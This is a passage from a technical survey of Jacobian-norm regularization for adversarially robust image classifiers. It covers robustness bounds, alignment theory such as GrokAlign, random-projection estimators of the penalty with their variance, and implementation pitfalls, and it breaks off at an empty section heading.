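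The bound also doesn't show which layer to penalize. Jakubovitz and Giryes proved a version for the Jacobian of the next-to-last layer, $J'$, assuming that the last weight matrix $W$ has perpendicular columns of length one. Since $J = W^\top J'$ and such a $W^\top$ never lengthens a vector, $\|J\|_F \le \|J'\|_F$, so the new bound is never better than the original. Penalizing the earlier layer also gave less robustness in their DeepFool and FGSM tests. They suggest that when the last layer was free to change, its weights could compensate for the penalty.

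### Average noise and the worst direction

To first order, random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ moves the logits by an expected squared length of $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. Whether the predicted class changes also depends on the gap. For Gaussian noise, the change in $g_k$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|J_y - J_k\|_2$. In the linear example with $\sigma = 0.5$, this standard deviation is 1.12 and the gap between classes 1 and 2 is 1.5, so noise reverses their order about 9% of the time. Halving the logits would leave that percentage unchanged, because it would halve both the gap and the standard deviation.

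An attacker chooses the direction, and then the spectral norm matters more. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values of $J$, while the spectral norm is the largest singular value alone. With fewer classes than input values, $J$ has at most $C$ nonzero singular values, so

$$\frac{\|J\|_F}{\sqrt C} \;\le\; \|J\|_2 \;\le\; \|J\|_F .$$

Suppose one Jacobian has a single nonzero singular value of 3 and another has nine singular values of 1. Both have a Frobenius norm of 3, so they incur the same penalty and respond equally to random noise on average. But a perturbation in the worst direction moves the logits three times as far with the first Jacobian as with the second.

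Stability under random noise also gives little assurance against an attack of the same length when the input has many dimensions. Noise with a root-mean-square length of $r$ spreads over all $d$ dimensions and moves the logits by about $r\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$, compared with $r\|J\|_2$ in the worst case. For a 32-by-32 colour image ($d = 3{,}072$) and ten classes, the worst case is between 18 and 55 times larger, and the lower figure applies when all ten singular values are equal.

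*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) uses this difference to argue for penalizing the spectral norm. It predicts that a Frobenius penalty, which only limits the largest singular value from above, will protect less well against iterative L2 attacks. (It mistakenly describes the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, but that sum is also an upper limit on the largest one, so the argument survives.)

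The margin bound also holds with $\|J\|_2$ in place of $\|J\|_F$, because $J_y - J_k$ equals $(e_y - e_k)^\top J$ and $e_y - e_k$ has length $\sqrt2$. In the example, this raises the bound from 0.34 to 0.40. The bound can improve by a factor of up to $\sqrt C$, and it improves most when the singular values are equal.

The spectral norm takes more computation, so many earlier methods limited the norm of each weight matrix instead. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) gives an algorithm for penalizing the spectral norm of $J$ itself, and reports better generalization than with earlier spectral penalties and continued protection against noise and attacks. Even the spectral norm is only a proxy, since the direction that $J$ stretches most does not necessarily bring any two logits closer together.

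Another candidate is the two-to-infinity norm, the L2 length of the longest row of $J$. The difference between any two rows has length at most twice that. For 100 perpendicular rows of length one, this bounds $\|J_y - J_k\|_2$ by 2, whereas the Frobenius norm bounds it by 14 and the true value is 1.41. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* predicts that this norm gives finer control when there are few classes and many pixels, and reports that penalizing it improved both generalization and robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

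### Attacks with an L∞ limit

Many tests on colour images use an L∞ limit of 8/255, which lets every input value move by up to about 3% of its range. For 3,072 values, such a change can have an L2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74 .$$

An L2 guarantee must therefore reach 1.74 to cover the whole L∞ limit. A guarantee of 0.5 covers an L∞ limit of only 2.3/255.

The first-order calculation changes as well. If every input value may move by $r$, the largest possible reduction of a gap is $r$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $J_y - J_k$, its L1 length. The first-order L∞ fooling distance is then

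$$\min_{k\neq y}\frac{g_k}{\|J_y - J_k\|_1}.$$

In the linear example this is $1.5/3 = 0.5$, as found earlier. A penalty on either the sum of the absolute entries of $J$ or the largest L1 length of any row (often called the infinity norm of $J$) directly limits every denominator.

The Frobenius norm can be a very poor measure of how much an L∞ attack can change a logit. A Jacobian row with a single entry of 1 and a row with 3,072 entries of $1/\sqrt{3072}$ both have an L2 length of 1, so they add the same amount to the penalty. Their L1 lengths are 1 and about 55, so the same L∞ attack can change the second row's logit about 55 times as much.

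Jakubovitz and Giryes noticed a similar mismatch with JSMA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time and tries to change as few as possible. Changing $n$ pixels by an amount $A$ gives a perturbation with L2 length $\sqrt n\,|A|$, but JSMA tries to keep only $n$ small, so $|A|$ can be as large as the pixel range allows. Changing 80 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white gives a length of 8.9, far larger than any L2 perturbation the penalty could plausibly protect against. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest this may be why the penalty did less well against JSMA on MNIST than a penalty on the gradient of the loss.

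### The curvature argument

Jakubovitz and Giryes's second theoretical argument concerns universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a classifier on many different images. Earlier work had linked these perturbations to positively curved class boundaries. A boundary's curvature depends on the second derivatives of the logits, so Jakubovitz and Giryes try to show that the penalty limits those derivatives.

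They approximate the Hessian of logit $k$, its matrix of second derivatives, by the outer product $J_k^\top J_k$. Their curvature measure for the boundary between classes 1 and 2 then becomes

$$x^\top(H_1 - H_2)\,x \;\approx\; (J_1x)^2 - (J_2x)^2 \;\le\; \|J\|_F^2\,\|x\|_2^2 ,$$

from which they conclude that a smaller norm makes positive curvature less likely.

The approximation fails for the tested networks, which use ReLU units and max pooling. Each logit is therefore piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, but the outer product of its gradient with itself is zero only where the gradient is zero. For the linear logit $z = 10x$, the second derivative is 0 but the approximation gives 100. Outer products of gradients are a reasonable approximation to the Hessian of some losses, such as the squared error near a good fit, because squaring the output creates an outer-product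 term that is absent from the Hessian of the output itself.

Rescaling is another problem, because halving all the logits divides the upper limit by four without moving any class boundary. In a ReLU network, a boundary bends only where it crosses from one linear piece to another, and the Jacobian at a single point contains no information about those bends. This argument is therefore no reason to expect the penalty to straighten boundaries, although it may still do so in practice.

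### A bound on the loss under attack

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, start from the loss under attack instead of the fooling distance. To first order, the most that an L2 change of length $r$ can add to the cross-entropy is $r$ times the length of its gradient, $J^\top(p - e_y)$. The vector $p - e_y$ is never longer than $\sqrt2$, so the increase is at most $\sqrt2\,r\|J\|_F$. The inequality $t \le \tfrac12(1+t^2)$ then produces the familiar squared penalty:

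$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2\le r}\mathrm{CE}(x+\varepsilon,y)\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\frac r2+r\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 .$$

For an L∞ limit, the same steps give $r$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $J$. By this argument, the penalty weight should grow with the size of the expected attack.

The squared bound is much too loose when the norm is large. At $\|J\|_F = 10$, the bound on the added loss is $14.1r$ before the last step of the derivation and $100.5r$ after it. Wu and Li therefore multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight, but with a weight below one, the penalized loss need not be an upper bound even to first order. In an experiment with one weight, the penalized loss stayed above the loss under PGD throughout training.

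Their main result concerns the generalization gap, the difference between the penalized loss on the training data and on new data. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases, trained on independent examples. It assumes limits on the input values, the weights, the loss and the Jacobian norm. A bias-free ReLU network satisfies

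$$f(x) = J(x)\,x ,$$

so a small Jacobian on the training data also keeps the logits there small, and this is how the norm comes to restrict the class. Let $q$ be an upper limit on the average squared Frobenius norm over the $n$ training examples, and let $P$ be the number of weights. Then the complexities of the loss and of the penalty are at most

$$12\,A_1\sqrt{\frac{2q}{n}\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2}\,\sqrt{\frac Pn}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 12\,A_2\,q\,\sqrt{\frac Pn}.$$

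The factors $A_1$ and $A_2$ depend on depth and weight size only through the square root of a logarithm, and both are at least 1.25. The difference between training loss and expected loss is at most twice the first complexity, plus twice the second complexity multiplied by the penalty weight, plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Both complexities fall with $q$, which is the theoretical argument for the penalty.

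These expressions are far too large to guarantee anything. The network in Wu and Li's experiments has roughly 110,000 weights and is trained on 1,000 images, so $\sqrt{P/n}$ is about 10. With the smallest $q$ they report, 3.1, and images of typical length 9, the first expression exceeds 3,000, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3.

The second complexity bound has a more serious problem. Its proof needs the Jacobian norm to vary smoothly with the weights, but Wu and Li assume only that no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero, which does not guarantee smoothness. For example, take one hidden unit, $f(x) = \max(0, u\cdot x)$, at $x = (1,0)$. With $u = (0.001,\,1)$ the unit is active and the squared norm is about 1, but with $u = (-0.001,\,1)$ it is inactive and the norm is zero. The unit's input is nonzero in both cases, yet a tiny change in the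 weights makes the norm jump. The proof would work if, for each training image, the same units were active in every network in the class, which is a severe restriction.

Wu and Li trained a five-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits and tested it on all 10,000 test digits. They paired the Frobenius penalty with an L2 attack of size 0.5 and the penalty on absolute entries with an L∞ attack of size 0.03. Both attacks used 20 steps of PGD. In the table, the norm is the squared Frobenius norm for L2 and the sum of absolute entries for L∞.

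| Attack | Effective penalty weight | Norm | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 1,280 | 89.5% | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| L2 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| L2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6% | 98.9% | 87.6% |
| L∞ | 0 | 2,289 | 89.5% | 84.7% | 70.3% |
| L∞ | 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| L∞ | 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8% | 99.7% | 88.7% |

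Both penalties raised robust test accuracy by about 18 points, and clean accuracy rose too. But the theory concerns the gap between training and test performance, which changed little in the L2 test. The gap went from 12.6 points without the penalty to 13.3 and then 11.3, while the squared norm fell by a factor of more than 400. Most of the improvement in robust test accuracy came from better robust accuracy on the training images.

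The attacks were mild. An L∞ change of 0.03 is about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same kind of image. Wu and Li report no comparison with an adversarially trained network. They also tested each penalty only against its matching attack, so the results do not show whether matching the penalty to the attack matters.

### Classifiers aligned with their training data

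The identity $f(x) = J(x)x$ also implies that only the part of each row of $J$ parallel to $x$ contributes to the logits at $x$. The perpendicular part adds to the norm and gives an attacker extra directions to exploit. The penalty could therefore increase the fooling distance by shrinking the perpendicular part, which would not reduce the gap between the logits at $x$.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, build a theory on this separation. They call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training point $x_i$,

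$$J(x_i) = c_i\,x_i^\top$$

for some vector $c_i$ with one entry per class. Every row is then a multiple of the training input itself. To first order, the logits of such a classifier respond to an image becoming brighter or darker overall and to nothing perpendicular to that.

In the linear example at $x = (1,\ 0.5)$, the aligned Jacobian that produces the same three logits has the rows $(2,\ 1)$, $(0.8,\ 0.4)$ and $(-0.8,\ -0.4)$. The squared norm falls from 10 to 6.6 and the first-order fooling distance rises from 0.67 to 1.12, while the logit gap stays at 1.5. The new distance equals the length of $x$, which is the largest possible for a local linear model without biases, because all its logits are zero, and therefore tied, at the zero input.

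The perpendicular part has no effect on the cross-entropy at $x$, but it increases the Jacobian penalty, so adding the penalty pushes training to remove it. Walker and colleagues show that penalizing the logits' response to small Gaussian noise has the same effect.

Their first theorem fixes a limit $\alpha$ and requires $\|J\|_F^2 + \|b\|_2^2 \le \alpha$ at each training point, where $b = f(x) - J(x)x$ is the local offset. If the loss is convex and the data are sparse, the classifier with the lowest training loss under this limit is normal-aligned. Sparse here means that normal-aligned classifiers can change the loss on each training example without changing it on the others. The theorem determines the Jacobian's direction, while $\alpha$ sets only its scale. In the bias-free case, the fooling distance is $\|x\|_2$ at any scale, consistent with the point about halved logits.

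The second theorem states that this aligned classifier has the largest possible local fooling distance. It needs a condition that excludes a zero Jacobian. A constant function that always gives the right class for $x$ would otherwise win, since no change to the input could ever fool it. Walker and colleagues therefore compare only linear models that classify $x$ correctly and satisfy

$$\frac{|b_y - b_k|}{\|J_y - J_k\|_2}\le\tau\qquad\text{for every } k\neq y .$$

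The fooling distance of such a model is at most $\|x\|_2 + \tau$. With biases, the classifier from the first theorem has a ratio of $1/\|x\|_2$, so it reaches this bound only if $\tau$ equals that ratio. Without biases, $\tau = 0$ and the bound simplifies to $\|x\|_2$.

They justify the exclusion by arguing that weight decay keeps the offsets small, so the slopes must provide the gap between logits. They then trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits with PGD-altered images, weight decay and a range of Jacobian penalties. With small penalties, the Jacobian norm grew during training. Only large penalties drove it to zero, and accuracy then dropped severely. The optimum in the theorem is therefore a nonzero Jacobian with the right direction, and a penalty strong enough to eliminate the slope goes past it. An earlier paper, *GrokAlign* (2025), based its claim of optimal robustness on a tendency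 of training towards low-rank Jacobians, but its summary of the result did not state this exclusion.

Alignment alone does not make a classifier robust. Walker and colleagues construct an aligned network with one hidden unit per training example, and each unit responds only to inputs close to its example. If all inputs have length 1 and the closest two have an inner product of 0.9, the units for those two switch on at an inner product of 0.95. Shortening either input by 0.05 then turns its unit off and makes all the logits equal, although the ceiling for inputs of this length is at least 1. The theorem also covers only training points, and this network cannot classify a new input that is far from every training example.

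### The GrokAlign experiments

Walker and colleagues' method, GrokAlign, trains a network with a penalty on the norms of the Jacobian and the offset. In practice, they estimate the squared Frobenius norm with a random projection. They tested it mainly on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on test data only much later. The table gives the average number of epochs (passes through the training data) that ten runs needed to reach a target test accuracy.

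| Task | Without the penalty | With GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among 40,000 | 148 | 97 |
| Parity of three bits among 40 | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 |

Every run with GrokAlign reached the target. Of two other methods for accelerating grokking, OrthoGrad never reached it on two of the five tasks, and Grokfast reached it in only one run in ten on MNIST with squared error.

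These speedups are large, but they come from set-ups that deliberately delay generalization. The MNIST networks had 1,024 training images and initial weights four times the usual size, and the target was a test accuracy of only 80%. The results also measure how quickly networks generalize, and the only robustness requirement was on the XOR task, where networks had to reach 95% accuracy on inputs with random noise as well.

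In a separate comparison on MNIST, GrokAlign produced more alignment and robustness than a penalty on the perpendicular part of $J$ alone, even though that penalty targets alignment directly. Walker and colleagues made kernel models for tabular data more aligned without a Jacobian penalty, by changing the starting point of training. The success rate of a PGD attack fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, which is evidence that alignment itself helps against attacks, but clean accuracy also fell from 84.9% to 83.2%.

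The theory fits small datasets best. When Walker and colleagues trained on 2,000 MNIST digits and added random rotations, shifts and noise, alignment fell as the alterations became stronger. Image classifiers usually train with such alterations, so the theorems' conditions are least likely to hold in the settings where researchers usually test robustness.

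## Estimating the penalty with random projections

Each training step with the Jacobian penalty requires the squared Frobenius norm of $J$ at every example in the batch, and its gradient with respect to the weights. Computing both exactly takes time proportional to the number of classes. Practical versions of the penalty instead multiply $J$ by one random vector and use the squared length of the result, which equals the penalty on average.

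### One backward pass per class

Software for training networks computes derivatives by backpropagation. A backward pass starts from a single number at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. To get a single number out of $C$ logits, choose a vector $v$ of length $C$ and form the weighted sum $v\cdot z$. The backward pass then returns

$$\frac{\partial (v\cdot z)}{\partial x} = vJ ,$$

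a vector-Jacobian product, without ever forming $J$.

If $v$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, the product is row $c$ of $J$. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows,

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \|e_cJ\|_2^2 ,$$

so the exact penalty takes $C$ backward passes, which means 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. Memory use grows as well, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of every pass until it has differentiated the penalty with respect to the weights. The passes have much of their computation in common, but as Varga and colleagues point out, the usual libraries do not reuse it.

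Computing $J$ column by column would take more passes than computing it row by row. A forward-mode pass computes $Ju$ for a vector $u$ of length $d$, so it yields one column at a time, and $J$ has 150,528 columns for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### One random vector in place of C

Suppose the entries of $v$ are random, with mean zero and variance one, and are uncorrelated with each other. In other words, $v$ has identity covariance. Writing $J_c$ for row $c$, the squared length of the product is

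$$\|vJ\|_2^2 = \sum_c v_c^2\,\|J_c\|_2^2 + \sum_{c\neq k} v_cv_k\,(J_c\cdot J_k).$$

On average $v_c^2$ is 1 and $v_cv_k$ is 0. The second sum therefore vanishes in expectation and the first becomes the squared Frobenius norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|_2^2 = \|J\|_F^2 .$$

A vector drawn uniformly from the unit sphere has length one, so its $C$ squared entries sum to 1 and each averages $1/C$. With such vectors the expectation is $\|J\|_F^2/C$, and the estimate needs an extra factor of $C$:

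$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|vJ\|_2^2 .$$

In 1990 Hutchinson proposed a method from numerical linear algebra for estimating the trace of a square matrix $A$, the sum of its diagonal entries, by averaging $vAv^\top$ over random vectors $v$. The Jacobian penalty is the trace of $A = JJ^\top$, whose diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows of $J$.

Varga and colleagues applied the estimator to classifiers in 2017 under the name SpectReg. They used Gaussian vectors and saw no practical difference when they tried vectors on the unit sphere. The Gaussian version is unbiased and the spherical version is unbiased up to a constant, though they state the reverse. The name refers to the spectral norm $\|J\|_2$, because the length of $vJ$ never exceeds it when $v$ is a unit vector. But that length is a poor estimate of the spectral norm. Its root-mean-square over random unit vectors is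 $\|J\|_F/\sqrt C$, which is about 32 times too small with $C = 1{,}000$ classes if all rows of $J$ are multiples of one vector.

Hoffman and colleagues used the spherical version in 2019, credited Varga and colleagues with finding it first, and analyzed its error.

### The error of a single draw

The error depends on the singular values of $J$. Their squares are the eigenvalues $a_1,\dots,a_C$ of $A = JJ^\top$, some of which may be zero. If $w$ holds the coordinates of $v$ along the eigenvectors of $A$, then $w$ is also uniform on the sphere, and the estimate is

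$$C\sum_i a_i w_i^2 .$$

For a uniform unit vector, $w_i^4$ averages $3/(C(C+2))$ and $w_i^2w_j^2$ averages $1/(C(C+2))$. Squaring the estimate, taking the average and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance,

$$\frac{2C}{C+2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2) - \frac{2}{C+2}\,(\mathrm{Tr}\,A)^2 .$$

Hoffman and colleagues reach the same expression by integrating over all rotations of the output space.

The two extremes are easiest to see after dividing by the squared mean. Let $r = (\mathrm{Tr}\,A)^2/\mathrm{Tr}(A^2)$, which roughly counts how many singular values matter. It is 1 when there is only one nonzero singular value and $C$ when all $C$ are equal. The relative variance is then

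$$\frac{2}{C+2}\left(\frac Cr - 1\right).$$

When $r = C$, $A$ is a multiple of the identity, so the rows of $J$ are perpendicular and equally long, and every unit vector gives the exact value. When $r = 1$, $J$ has rank one, so its rows are all multiples of one vector, and the relative variance reaches $2(C-1)/(C+2)$, the maximum for any network or dataset. This is 1.5 for ten classes and almost 2 for a thousand, so the standard deviation of a single draw is 122% and 141% of the true value, respectively.

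Hoffman and colleagues speculate that the error might be smaller when there are very many classes. For large $C$, the formula gives a relative variance close to $2/r$, so the error is smaller only if many singular values are of similar size. GrokAlign, the method of Walker and colleagues from the previous section, aims for a normal-aligned classifier, whose Jacobian has rank one. The better GrokAlign works, the larger the relative error of the penalty it computes.

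For a small example, take three classes, two inputs and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared Frobenius norm of $J$ is 5. The unit vector $v = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ gives $vJ = (1.6,\ 0.6)$, with squared length 2.92, so the estimate is $3 \times 2.92 = 8.76$. The vector $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ selects the third row of $J$, which is all zeros, so the estimate is 0. The diagonal entries of $A$ are 4, 1 and 0, so $\mathrm{Tr}(A^2) = 17$ and $(\mathrm{Tr}\,A)^2 = 25$. The variance of the estimate is $20.4 - 10 = 10.4$, and the standard deviation is about 3.2.

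### Gaussian vectors and random signs

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, give the variances for two other common choices of $v$. With independent standard Gaussian entries, the variance is

$$2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2),$$

which always exceeds the spherical value, since the length of a Gaussian vector fluctuates as well as its direction. With entries of $+1$ or $-1$, each with probability one half, it is

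$$2\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}^2 .$$

Random signs thus never do worse than Gaussian entries, and they give the exact penalty when the rows of $J$ are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The table gives standard deviations for the Jacobian above and for the Jacobian of the three-class linear classifier from the first section. The rows of the second Jacobian are not perpendicular.

| Random vector | Rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0); true value 5 | Rows (2, 1), (0, 2), (−1, 0); true value 10 |
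|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, multiplied by 3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Gaussian | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Random signs | 0 | 5.7 |

Whether random signs or the sphere gives the lower variance depends on the Jacobian. If all ten rows of a ten-class Jacobian are the same, the relative variance is 1.8 with random signs and 1.5 with the sphere.

### Averaging over a batch

The penalty is an average over the batch, so independent errors on different examples partly cancel. With ten classes, rank-one Jacobians and 100 examples of equal norm, the relative error falls from 122% to

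$$\frac{\sqrt{1.5}}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 12\% .$$

Three projections per example would reduce the error to 7%. If a few examples have much larger Jacobians than the rest, the errors cancel less. For instance, when ten of the 100 examples account for the whole penalty, the error is 39%.

For the estimation errors to cancel across a batch, each example also needs its own random vector. Varga and colleagues' published TensorFlow code draws one Gaussian vector and applies it to the whole batch. If all the examples had the same rank-one Jacobian, every estimate in the batch would be wrong by the same factor, and the relative error would stay at 141% for any batch size.

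These figures describe the value of the penalty, whereas training uses its gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient of the estimate is still correct on average, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. But it can be much noisier than the value. For a linear classifier, $J$ equals the weight matrix $W$, and the exact gradient of $\frac12\|W\|_F^2$ is $W$ itself. The spherical estimate has the gradient

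$$C\,v^\top v\,W ,$$

which has rank one whatever $W$ is. Its expected squared distance from $W$ works out at $(C-1)\|W\|_F^2$, a relative error of $\sqrt{C-1}$. For ten classes the error is three times the length of the true gradient, and averaging over 100 examples reduces it to 30%. For 1,000 classes and a batch of 256, the error is still about twice the length of the true gradient, although the penalty's value is accurate to within 9%.

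A single projection measures the slope of the logits along only one direction in the space of classes, so each example reduces the slope in that direction and leaves the others for later steps. Training can tolerate a lot of noise from this sampling because the errors also cancel across steps, and the MNIST runs by Hoffman and colleagues had 150,000 of them. Experiments are needed to find how much noise is too much for a deep network with many classes, because the variance formula doesn't determine this.

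### The algorithm step by step

Hoffman and colleagues' algorithm takes a batch of inputs, the logits the network just computed for them, and a number of projections $n$, usually 1.

1. Set the running total to zero, then carry out steps 2 to 6 once for each projection.
2. Draw $C$ standard Gaussian numbers for every example in the batch.
3. Divide each example's numbers by their joint length, which turns them into a random point $v$ on the unit sphere.
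4. Lay the logits of the whole batch end to end in one long vector, do the same with the random numbers, and take the dot product. The result is a single number, the sum of $v\cdot z$ over all examples.
5. Run one backward pass from this number to the inputs. An example's logits depend only on its own input, so the part of the gradient that belongs to input $x$ is exactly $vJ(x)$ for that example.
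6. Add up the squared lengths of all these vectors, multiply by $C$, divide by $n$ and by the batch size, and add the result to the total.
7. When all the projections are done, differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

Step 4 is what makes the method fast, since a single backward pass serves the entire batch.

Facebook's *jacobian_regularizer*, the authors' own PyTorch implementation, follows these steps closely. It uses one projection by default. Setting the number of projections to −1 replaces the random vectors with the $C$ unit vectors $e_c$, which gives the exact penalty. PyTorch does not normally track derivatives with respect to the input images, so users have to turn this on, even when they only want to measure the Jacobian norm of a trained network.

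The package includes an example that trains a network with two hidden layers on MNIST at $\lambda = 0.1$. In the sample output, half the squared norm falls from 3.66 before training to 0.98 after five epochs, with a test accuracy of 97.0%. The accuracy covers all 10,000 test images, but the norms cover only the 16 images in the last batch, because the evaluation function computes averages over the test set and then returns the last batch's values instead.

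### Differentiating a second time

Step 7 differentiates a derivative. PyTorch can do this if it records the operations of the first backward pass, as it does for the forward pass. The code requests this recording with the `create_graph` option.

At first sight, the second differentiation should fail for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a slope of 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. But the penalty needs the derivative of the slope with respect to the weights, and the slope is a product of weights. With one hidden unit, $f(x) = b\max(0, ax)$ has the slope $ab$ for positive $a$ and $x$. Half its square has the derivatives

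$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\frac{(ab)^2}{2} = ab^2, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\frac{(ab)^2}{2} = a^2b .$$

At $a = b = 2$, the penalty's derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ both equal 8. One gradient step of size 0.01 reduces both weights to 1.92 and the squared slope from 16 to 13.6. In a deep ReLU network, every weight matrix in the product for $J$ receives a gradient in the same way.

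In ReLU networks, the penalty's gradient lacks the part that would change which units are active. Hoffman and colleagues derived this gradient in closed form for fully connected networks, and every term for a bias contains a second derivative of the activation function, which is zero for a ReLU away from its kink. The penalty therefore has no direct effect on the biases of a ReLU network. Lowering a bias far enough would switch a unit off and remove its slope, but the gradient does not reflect this. Their MNIST network uses the hyperbolic tangent, which curves smoothly, so the penalty can also push its units towards the flat ends of their range, as it did in the contractive autoencoder.

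Hoffman and colleagues suggest using the closed form, which they call cyclopropagation, to avoid random projections. It multiplies the layers' Jacobians in a cycle, going backwards from a given layer to the input, forwards through the whole network, and back to that layer. Each product includes the full matrix $J$, which has $C$ rows, so the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of classes.

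### What λ means in different implementations

In the formula for the estimate that Hoffman and colleagues print in the main text, the factor $C$ is missing:

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\|v^\mu J\|_2^2 \qquad\text{(as printed)}.$$

For unit vectors, the average of the right side is $\|J\|_F^2/C$, so the printed formula is missing a factor of $C$. The algorithm and the code both include it. Implementing the printed formula with $\lambda = 0.01$ gives an effective $\lambda$ of 0.001 with ten classes and 0.00001 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

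The opposite mistake is to include a factor of $C$ when the Gaussian vectors have not been normalized. These vectors need no factor, so the penalty becomes $C$ times too strong. A comment in the Facebook code could cause a similar error because it gives the length of the random vector as $\sqrt C$, whereas the code produces vectors of length 1 and multiplies by $C$ afterwards.

The placement of a factor of one half also varies. Hoffman and colleagues multiply the squared norm by $\lambda/2$ in their loss. Their algorithm returns the full squared norm, while the code returns half of it.

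The scale of the inputs matters even more. The MNIST example divides pixel values by 0.3081 before passing them to the network, and the code differentiates with respect to these scaled values, so the penalty is about a tenth of what it would be for raw pixels between 0 and 1. Varga and colleagues' best $\lambda$ was 0.03 for a small subset of CIFAR-10 but 20,000 for TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would by itself raise the appropriate $\lambda$ by a factor of 65,025, so input scale may be the main reason for the difference.

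### Batch normalization

Step 5 of the algorithm assumes that an example's logits depend only on its own input. Batch normalization, a standard component of residual networks, violates this assumption during training. It subtracts the batch mean from each unit's value and divides by the batch standard deviation, so changing one image has a slight effect on the logits of all the others.

The backward pass then returns $vJ(x)$ plus the effects of $x$ on every other example in the batch. If the random vectors are independent, the cross terms between examples vanish on average, and the expected estimate is the sum of the squared derivatives of all the batch's logits with respect to $x$. The change can be small. For example, if a single logit equals $w$ times the difference between the input and the batch average, the estimate for a batch of 100 is $0.99\,w^2$ on average, compared with $w^2$ for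 a network with a fixed average.

Using the same vector for the whole batch is much riskier. In this example, the logits of the batch always sum to zero, so the derivative of their sum is zero and the penalty disappears. Real networks have ReLU units after the normalization, so the cancellation is only partial. Varga and colleagues' code uses a shared vector. On a small MNIST training set, their penalty raised the accuracy of a plain network from 96.99% to 97.59%, but with batch normalization only from 96.89% to 96.94%. The smaller gain is consistent with partial cancellation, though the batch-normalized network may have had less to gain for other reasons.

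The exact mode of the Facebook code has the same weakness, because it applies each $e_c$ to all examples at once. On a network with batch normalization in training mode, its result can therefore be further from the intended penalty than the random estimate. Computing the penalty with fixed averages and standard deviations, as the network uses at test time, solves the problem but requires a second forward pass.

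### Comparisons with the exact penalty

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with either one projection, three projections or the exact penalty, using batches of 100 and $\lambda = 0.01$. Over five runs of each, the curves for test accuracy and for the Jacobian norm on test images were almost indistinguishable throughout training.

Varga and colleagues made a similar comparison on 2,000 MNIST digits, with ten runs per method. Accuracy was 97.79% with the Gaussian projection and 97.76% with the exact penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both methods worked best at $\lambda = 0.03$, as expected if the Gaussian estimate is unbiased without an extra factor. The whole batch shared one random vector, which is the noisiest way to draw it, so the result also suggests that noise in the estimate does little harm.

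Cui and colleagues argue that the estimator's variance is large enough to hinder training and generalization. They propose penalizing the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm, because an iterative method can compute it accurately. They report much better robustness with the spectral penalty on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But switching penalties changes both the norm and the noise, so the improvement may not come from the lower variance.

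The two MNIST comparisons hold the norm fixed, so they are more direct evidence on noise. Given their results, one projection is unlikely to do any harm with ten classes. They are weak evidence about 1,000 classes, where the gradient may be far noisier and an exact run would take a great deal of compute.

### The cost of a training step

Hoffman and colleagues reported that training on MNIST with the one-projection penalty took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest increase they saw was a factor of about 2, for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10.

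A rough count of operations suggests a factor of about 2. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an ordinary backward pass takes about two, because it computes derivatives with respect to both the layers' inputs and their weights. The penalty adds about one unit for the pass back to the image and two for differentiating through that pass, which doubles the total from three to six. A small network probably spends much of its time on other work, such as loading data, so the relative increase is lower.

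By the same count, the exact penalty adds three units per class. With ten classes, a training step then takes 11 times as much computation, close to the tenfold slowdown that Sokolić and colleagues measured on MNIST. For ImageNet, it takes about 1,000 times as much. Hoffman and colleagues' statement that a single projection reduces the computation by orders of magnitude holds for ImageNet, but with ten classes the reduction is closer to a factor of five.

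### Random vectors on the input side

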